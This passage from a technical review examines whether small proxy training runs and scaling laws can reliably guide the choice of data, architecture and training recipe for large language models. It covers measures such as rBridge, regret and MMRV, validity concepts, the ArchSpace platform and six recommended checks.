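Counting wrong tokens gives partial credit, but it explained little more than accuracy did. Almost all of the improvement came from giving the small model good reasoning as input, and the weights added very little.

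These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each comes from tracking a single pair of models through training. Both models improve as they see more text, so any measure that improves steadily will track the large model's accuracy. The number of training tokens might have tracked it nearly as well, but the team did not include it in the comparison. The experiment shows that rBridge can detect progress that does not show up in accuracy, but it does not show that rBridge can pick the better of two recipes.

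Two other experiments address that choice. On the DataDecide corpora, rBridge reached 80.8 percent decision accuracy with proxies of fewer than 100 million parameters. Five older measures needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to rank the corpora equally well. But the target model had only 1.2 billion parameters, and the team used only two fairly easy benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because harder ones were too noisy at that size.

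The team also applied curves fitted on one corpus to a second one, with a proxy of 1 billion parameters and a target of 7 billion. The forecasts ranked the two corpora correctly on all five benchmarks. The average error was 2.5 points, though on CommonsenseQA the forecast was 54.3 percent and the true accuracy was 44.6 percent. This is a weak test of ranking because there were only two corpora, and always guessing that the first corpus was better would have been right on four of the five benchmarks.

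### Eighty measures from one reading

Patel and colleagues, whose measure ranked the DataDecide corpora with models of only 4 million parameters, also start from expert solutions. At each token, they calculate ten quantities, such as whether the expert's token is the model's top prediction, where it ranks among the model's predictions, and how uncertain the model is. They average each quantity in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model is uncertain. This gives 80 measures from one pass through each solution. Unlike rBridge, the method does not need the expert's probabilities, so the solutions can come from people or from commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

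The team first tested whether the measures could rank 18 finished reasoning models, which came from six families and had 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The six benchmarks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. In each round, the team used four benchmarks to choose or combine measures, then tried to predict the models' ranking on the other two.

| Method | Average Spearman's rho |
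|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Three measures combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

Both kinds of loss probably did so badly because the models differed in training data and in what their developers did after pretraining. The 0.81 may be somewhat too high, because in each round the researchers fitted the combination on 60 percent of the models but scored it on all 18, so most of the models it was scored on had also been used to fit it.

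In another test, the team tried to forecast the progress of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and extrapolated to step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points with their measures, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute alone. But their measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, the forecast from their measures was off by 6.9 points, while the one from compute alone was almost exact.

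The experiments don't cover the case where developers most need help, which is choosing data to train large models for hard reasoning. DataDecide compares many corpora, but only on easy benchmarks and with small target models. The tests on hard reasoning either compare finished models or follow a single recipe. Patel and colleagues know of no collection like DataDecide for reasoning tasks, so they could not test whether their measures pick the best data for those tasks.

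### Equal loss and equal ability

If models with the same pretraining loss always had the same abilities, developers could choose recipes by loss and ignore the tasks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with over 6,000 checkpoints from different models. They found that task loss follows from the loss on general text by a curve of this form:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

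$E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{task}}$ are the lowest losses the model could reach with its training data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, the length of its texts or the optimizer settings left the curve almost unchanged. Changing the architecture or tokenizer shifted it only slightly, but changing the training data shifted it a lot.

The table compares Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, a design that keeps a running memory instead of using attention. Each model has about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens.

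| Training text | Model | Average loss on general text | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predict general text equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model has a much lower task loss. The difference is largest on MMLU, where the loss is 2.24 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 after training on C4. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest loss on general text but does far worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu model. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, so it probably contains more of what school-style questions require.

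The results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues are good evidence for using loss to compare optimizers or model sizes on fixed data, but weaker evidence about abilities, because the study compared losses on right answers, not the number of questions that models got right. Even those losses sometimes differed noticeably. On ARC Easy, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.27 and the Llama model 5.73, although both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text.

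Tay's architecture comparison seems to contradict the finding, since designs with the same loss on the same data had very different SuperGLUE scores. Mamba's result makes it harder to attribute these differences solely to the lack of ordinary attention. One difference is that Tay's team fine-tuned the models before testing them, while Mayilvahanan's did not. Fine-tuning can lead to different scores for models with equal loss, even when they share an architecture and training data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports such cases among models pretrained with different weight decay. The weight decay value that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best reasoning after fine-tuning.

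### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers now train most reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study whether results before this stage predict results after it. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move was right.

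For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, so they started ahead and extended their lead, which makes a ranking reversal unlikely. Longer pretraining again led to better results and faster improvement in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

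The prediction was less simple when the team gave each model 16 attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any succeeded. Reinforcement learning barely raised this score in the larger models, and sometimes lowered it slightly. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made very rare correct moves more common, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

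Allowing several attempts can also make a small model's score more informative. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that models that score higher with several attempts before reinforcement learning generally also do so afterwards, and suggests using the earlier score as a quick check of whether the training will work.

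These experiments mostly compared models pretrained for different lengths of time. Changes to the training between pretraining and reinforcement learning can mislead a developer more easily. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) studied models that first learned from worked solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. Training on only short solutions, rather than solutions of varied length, often gave better scores after the first stage but worse ones after the second. Adding more worked solutions raised both scores for a Mistral model, but for Qwen3 models it raised the first score substantially and left the final one unchanged. A proxy experiment that stops before reinforcement learning can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong recipe, even if the proxy is as large as the target.

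## How to check that a proxy can be trusted

A proxy experiment can fail in several unrelated ways, so developers need more than one kind of check. König and colleagues sort the risks using four terms from the social sciences. They define the effect of a change $a$ to a training recipe $\psi$ as

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[\,y(a)\mid\psi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y(\emptyset)\mid\psi\,]$$

where $y(a)$ is the result with the change, $y(\emptyset)$ is the result without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random variation between runs.

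Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding mathematical text to the training data would make a 90-billion-parameter model better at reasoning, and tests this on 1-billion-parameter models. Statistical validity means that the measured difference is reliable. If the developer trains only one small model with the extra text and one without, a one-point gap in their scores could easily come from the random seeds. Internal validity means that the extra text caused the difference. This holds if the two groups of small models are otherwise the same. It could fail if the developer compared two published models instead, because the one with more mathematical text might also be newer and have a better architecture.

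External validity means that the effect carries over to the recipe the developer cares about. For a proxy recipe $\psi'$, König and colleagues require $\tau(a,y;\psi) = \tau(a,y;\psi')$. A developer who only needs a yes or no can use a weaker condition, because the answer is right whenever the two effects have the same sign. Construct validity means that the experiment measures what the question is about. It is in doubt if the developer fine-tunes a finished model on the mathematical text instead of pretraining with it, or measures loss instead of reasoning. Privacy researchers, for example, often measure memorization by fine-tuning a model on the same documents several times. This overstates the risk from pretraining, where a model typically trains on a document once and soon forgets it.

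Training more proxies under better control improves statistical and internal validity, but it cannot establish external validity because the extra proxies are also small. König and colleagues conclude that only additional runs at a larger scale can establish it. A scaling law that fits the small runs well is not enough, because very different laws can fit them equally well, as in the comparison of pre-norm and post-norm.

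Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far such laws can diverge. For an artificial set of small runs, they found two laws whose fitting errors were both within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real sets of runs, they searched for laws that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure, and the most extreme of these differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that range arises because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible, which let more laws qualify. Better fitting would narrow the range, but the artificial example shows that it can still be wide.

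### A good forecast for one recipe

Some long extrapolations have nevertheless been very accurate. DeepSeek forecast how its 67-billion-parameter model would perform using proxies with a thousandth of the compute. A more recent example comes from Delphi, a set of 88 runs that all follow one recipe. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's forecasts for the seven largest runs were off by an average of 0.018 in loss, although one of those runs used 333 times the compute of any of the 81 smaller ones. Hoffmann's formula, fitted to those 81 runs, was off by 0.149.

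DeepSeek's success does not show that comparing small models would have revealed the better of two recipes. To test that, DeepSeek would have needed to train a second 67-billion-parameter model with a recipe that ranked lower in the proxy tests. The curve that worked for one recipe also can't be used to predict the other's results, because scaling laws can change with the training data. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek's own report, among other studies, as evidence of this.

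Delphi's average error of 0.018 is about as large as the gap Merrill's team predicted between its hybrid and its Transformer at 7 billion parameters. If the forecast for one model were 0.018 too high and the forecast for the other 0.018 too low, the predicted gap would be wrong by 0.036.

### What a correlation guarantees

When developers have full-size results for several candidates, they often use a single correlation to summarize how well the proxy agrees with those results. Viola uses worst-case regret to measure how much a developer could lose by relying on that correlation. This is the largest regret that any proxy with the reported correlation or higher could cause.

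The calculation covers a table of candidates and tasks, such as 25 corpora and ten benchmarks. A developer can use the proxy to choose a candidate for each task, or the one with the best average across tasks. The correlation is Pearson's $r$, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is calculated over all combinations of candidate and task together.

A proxy can have a high $r$ and still lead to terrible choices. Suppose 20 candidates take two tests. On the easy test, 19 score 1 and one scores 0. On the hard test, one scores 1 and 19 score 0. The proxy gives every candidate 0.95 on the easy test and 0.05 on the hard one. Its scores have a correlation of exactly 0.9 with the real scores, although they don't distinguish between the candidates. A tiny error in the proxy's scores could therefore rank a failing candidate first on each test, and the developer would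 choose a candidate that scores 0 when another scores 1.

Viola proves that with $K$ candidates, a correlation guarantees nothing about the choices for individual tasks unless

$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

For $r = 0.9$, the left side is 0.19. An exact calculation shows that with 15 or more candidates, a proxy with this correlation could pick a candidate with the lowest possible score on every task while another had the highest. With 25 candidates, the correlation must be above 0.94 to rule out this outcome. Rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's are no better when computed over the whole table.

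### Weighting mistakes by their size

The weakness of a correlation is that a costly mistake can lower it very little. Viola recommends the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which researchers introduced to test robot simulators. It is measured in the same units as the regret:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ \max_{j}\ |p_{it}-p_{jt}|$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_{it}$ is the real result of candidate $i$ on task $t$. The maximum covers only the candidates $j$ that the proxy ranks incorrectly relative to $i$, and it is zero if there are none.

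Among the five invented networks P to T from the beginning of the report, the proxies ranked P first, but at full size Q's loss was 0.05 lower than P's, and R's was 0.03 lower than P's. The largest violation is 0.05 for P, 0.05 for Q and 0.03 for R, while S and T have none, so the MMRV is 0.13/5 = 0.026. If the proxy has a single favourite on each task, the average regret is at most $K/2$ times the MMRV, which here is 2.5 × 0.026 = 0.065. The actual regret was 0.05. If the proxies had also ranked two nearly equal networks in the wrong order, the MMRV would have barely increased, whereas Kendall's tau counts every wrong pair the same.

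Even with a perfect MMRV, a developer who wants one candidate for all tasks can still choose the wrong one. Suppose that full-size models score 60 and 40 on two benchmarks after training on corpus A, and 50 and 70 after training on corpus B. Small models score 45 and 30 with A, and 30 and 32 with B. They order the corpora correctly on both benchmarks, so the MMRV is zero. But averaged over the two benchmarks, A is better in the small models (37.5 against 31) and worse at full size (50 against 60). Viola therefore asks researchers to publish the complete results at both scales, or at least the MMRV and every candidate's average.

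### Regret in two collections of real results

Viola applied the same reasoning to the 25 corpora and ten benchmarks of DataDecide. Suppose a proxy ranks the worst corpus first and the other 24 in the correct order. It misjudges only the 24 pairs that include the worst corpus, out of 300, so its decision accuracy is 0.92. But a developer who followed it would lose 7.6 points of average accuracy, the full gap between the best and worst corpora. None of the 13 smaller model sizes reached 0.92, so their decision accuracies alone could not have ruled out choosing the worst corpus.

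The actual choices were much better than that, though often not very good. At 9 of the 13 sizes, the corpus that the small models ranked first scored more than a point below the best one.

Choosing a corpus separately for each benchmark gives a similar result. The scores of the 530-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.977 with the target scores. Even with the target scores known, that correlation did not rule out the largest possible loss, 12.1 points. The MMRV lowered the limit on the loss to 5.0 points. The correlation was probably so high partly because the same benchmarks are easy for small and large models, as in the example with two tests.

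Viola also examined 13 training-free scores for the 15,625 networks in NAS-Bench-201. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.942, but with so many candidates, even that correlation alone guaranteed nothing. Given the networks' true accuracies on three image collections, an average loss of 67 points was still consistent with every score's Pearson correlation, and the limit based on MMRV was at least 33.5 points for every score. The actual loss was 2.0 points for the best score and 5.4 for the median score.

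These limits are worst cases and don't measure how likely a large loss is. They cover every proxy that could have the reported correlation, including many that no real experiment would produce. When Viola simulated proxies with purely random errors, the limit from the correlation was 31 to 180 times the average regret, depending on the size of the errors, and the limit from the MMRV was 4.6 to 6.5 times the average regret. A developer who sees a correlation of 0.9 among 25 candidates therefore has no reason to expect a large loss, but should still ask for the regret itself.

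The best measure of a proxy's reliability depends on the decision the proxy will inform. In the architecture-search results, the MMRV was worse than the ordinary correlation at identifying which training-free scores led to low regret. For a developer who plans to train a score's top 100 networks and keep the best, the share of truly good networks among those 100 was a much better guide than Spearman's rho. Across the 13 scores, that share had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with low regret, compared with 0.22 for rho.

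### Testing a proxy on past decisions

Companies that often update the same model can check a proxy against changes whose effects on the full-size model they already know. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta for models that choose what to show users. They tried several ways of shrinking the model and its data, and kept the one that best reproduced the effects of earlier changes to the architecture, input features or data. They also trained identical models repeatedly to measure how much results vary by chance.

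They then tested the chosen proxy on 14 changes they had not used to choose it. Only six had effects on the full-size network that were larger than chance variation, and the proxy ranked those six perfectly. Across all 14, Spearman's rho was 0.755, but the order of the other eight hardly matters because their effects could be noise. Guessing would put six changes in the right order only once in 720 attempts on average, so the perfect ranking is unlikely to be luck.

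A larger model, which needed about 35 times as much arithmetic for each prediction, was harder to shrink. When the team used the proxy's results directly, the average error in predicting the effects of changes was 2.15 times the chance variation for one kind of click and 1.75 times for another. Extrapolating the proxies' learning curves reduced these errors to about 0.7 and 0.75 times the chance variation. The team suggests rejecting a proxy if more than 15 to 20 percent of known changes help the small model and hurt the large one, or the reverse.

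This is better evidence for choosing between recipes than DeepSeek's forecast, because each past change provides a comparison between recipes at both scales. It applies best to changes like those already tested. For new architectures, Wesanekar and colleagues recommend also running selected experiments at full size.

### ArchSpace's larger test runs

Most academic teams have no such history. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public platform where researchers can test a new language-model architecture against shared baselines, with the same training data, tokenizer and validation text. A proposal first goes through small runs at five compute budgets: $10^{18}$, $3 \times 10^{18}$, $10^{19}$, $3 \times 10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations. Researchers can choose among three levels of tuning.

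| Level | Model sizes at each budget | Learning rate and batch size | Runs for all five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, close to the baseline's best | Copied from the baseline | 5 |
| 2 | Four to six | Copied from the baseline | 20 to 30 |
| 3 | Four to six | Searched at each size, for example with 16 combinations | 320 to 480 |

The level that uses the least compute suits small changes to the baseline. It could make a good but very different architecture look bad, because the baseline's learning rate and model size may not suit that architecture.

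The team tuned two baselines at the third level. They follow the designs of Qwen3.5, which has three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, and OLMo3, which has three sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. For the lowest loss at each size and amount of data, the team used a variant of Hoffmann's formula:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

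$M$ is the number of training operations per token, which grows with model size, and $D$ is the number of tokens. The exponent $\gamma$ was 0.51 for Qwen3.5 and 0.40 for OLMo3. Fixing $\gamma$ at 1, as in Hoffmann's version, raised the average error on the best small runs from 0.13 to 0.48 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 0.11 to 0.62 percent for OLMo3. A second term adds the loss caused by a poor learning rate or batch size. The full formula matched all the small runs with average errors of 0.25 and 0.27 percent.

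Wang and colleagues then fixed all the constants and trained larger models, using up to about ten times the largest budget in the fit. Finally, for each baseline, they trained a model of about a billion parameters on roughly 150 billion tokens, which was far more tokens per parameter than the small runs had used at that size.

| Architecture | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
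|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 1.79 billion | 9 | 2.634 | 2.629 | +0.18% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.64 billion | 9 | 2.550 | 2.542 | +0.31% |
| OLMo3 | 1.91 billion | 12 | 2.605 | 2.613 | −0.30% |
| OLMo3 | 3.36 billion | 13 | 2.477 | 2.489 | −0.49% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.21 billion | 130 | 2.526 | 2.488 | +1.52% |
| OLMo3 | 1.00 billion | 157 | 2.552 | 2.537 | +0.56% |

The average error in the first four rows is only 0.32 percent, but the predicted losses were too high for Qwen3.5 and too low for OLMo3. These small errors could explain why OLMo3 appears set to overtake Qwen3.5 as the compute budget grows. With the best model size for each budget, the fitted laws put Qwen3.5 ahead by 0.026 at $10^{20}$ operations and by only 0.002 at $10^{21}$. Correcting each forecast by the error in that architecture's largest test run in the first four rows increases Qwen3.5's lead at $10^{21}$ to about 0.02.

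In the long runs, the formula again predicted the right winner but underestimated its lead, predicting a gap of 0.026 when the measured gap was 0.050. Part of the measured gap may be due to tuning, because the team searched for the best learning rate and batch size for Qwen3.5 in these runs and reused them for OLMo3. The OLMo3 model was also somewhat smaller.

The formula was much worse at predicting the best learning rate. In the long Qwen3.5 runs, the best rate was 0.003, about 3.6 times the predicted one. Stopping the runs just before the final learning-rate decay would have hidden this, because at that point a run at 0.0008, close to the predicted rate, had the lowest loss of the eleven, and the run at 0.003 was eighth. By the end, the run at 0.003 had the lowest loss and the one at 0.0008 had the highest. Their losses differed by only 0.024, but that is close to the gap the formula had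 predicted between the architectures.

### A sequence of checks

These results support a sequence of six checks, each of which can expose a different failure.

1. Tune each candidate separately at each size, and let every run finish its learning-rate schedule. Otherwise a candidate may lose only because the shared settings suit it badly. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* points out that researchers often use identical settings precisely because they want the comparison to be fair. The best value should also lie inside the range tested. In ArchSpace, the smallest Qwen3.5 model did best at the highest learning rate on its grid at three of the four budgets where the team trained it, so an even higher rate might have worked better.

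2. Repeat the runs with different random seeds, to find out whether a lead is larger than the noise. If the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a lead of $d$ is twice its standard error when each candidate has $n = 8(\sigma/d)^2$ runs. With $\sigma = 0.005$, a lead of 0.01 takes two runs per candidate, and a lead of 0.005 takes eight. The target's results are noisy too. Heineman and colleagues suggest that when a forecasting error is smaller than the target's own noise, its small size is due to chance.

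3. Use at least three sizes that are far apart. A single size cannot reveal that the losing candidate is catching up, and sizes close together can do so only if the noise is very low. Suppose a developer estimates from two sizes how fast the gap between two candidates changes, on a logarithmic scale. If the larger model has 32 times as many parameters as the smaller one instead of twice as many, the estimate is five times as precise for the same noise. The third size shows whether the change is steady.

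4. Hold out a larger size. The developer fits the scaling laws without it, writes down a forecast for every candidate, and only then trains the larger models. This can expose a law that fits the small runs but extrapolates badly, including one with the wrong formula. With the same kind of formula as ArchSpace's, *Skaling* (2026) predicted 112 expensive runs from cheaper ones with an average error of 0.60 percent. The error with Hoffmann's version was 3.9 times as large. The ArchSpace results suggest comparing the predicted gap between candidates with the measured one as well, since a low average error can hide errors of opposite sign.

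5. Report the regret of the proxy's choice, along with the results of every candidate at both scales. This reveals a rare but expensive mistake that a high correlation or decision accuracy can conceal. A team with records of past changes can calculate the regret for those before it relies on the proxy for new ones.

6. Train several finalists at full size, as EcoNAS did with the last five networks of its staged search. This catches a proxy whose favourite is bad but whose other top candidates are good. In the example with 25 corpora, the proxy put the worst corpus first but ranked the rest perfectly, so the best corpus came second. A developer who tested two finalists would have found it and lost nothing. For a list of five finalists to contain only the five worst corpora, the proxy would have to get at least 100 of the 300 pairs wrong, which would lower its decision accuracy to 67 percent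 or less.

A developer who can do only one full-size run has to compare the finalists at the largest size that still allows several runs. The held-out test then checks the proxy's predictions only up to that size, and applying them to the full-size network is still extrapolation.
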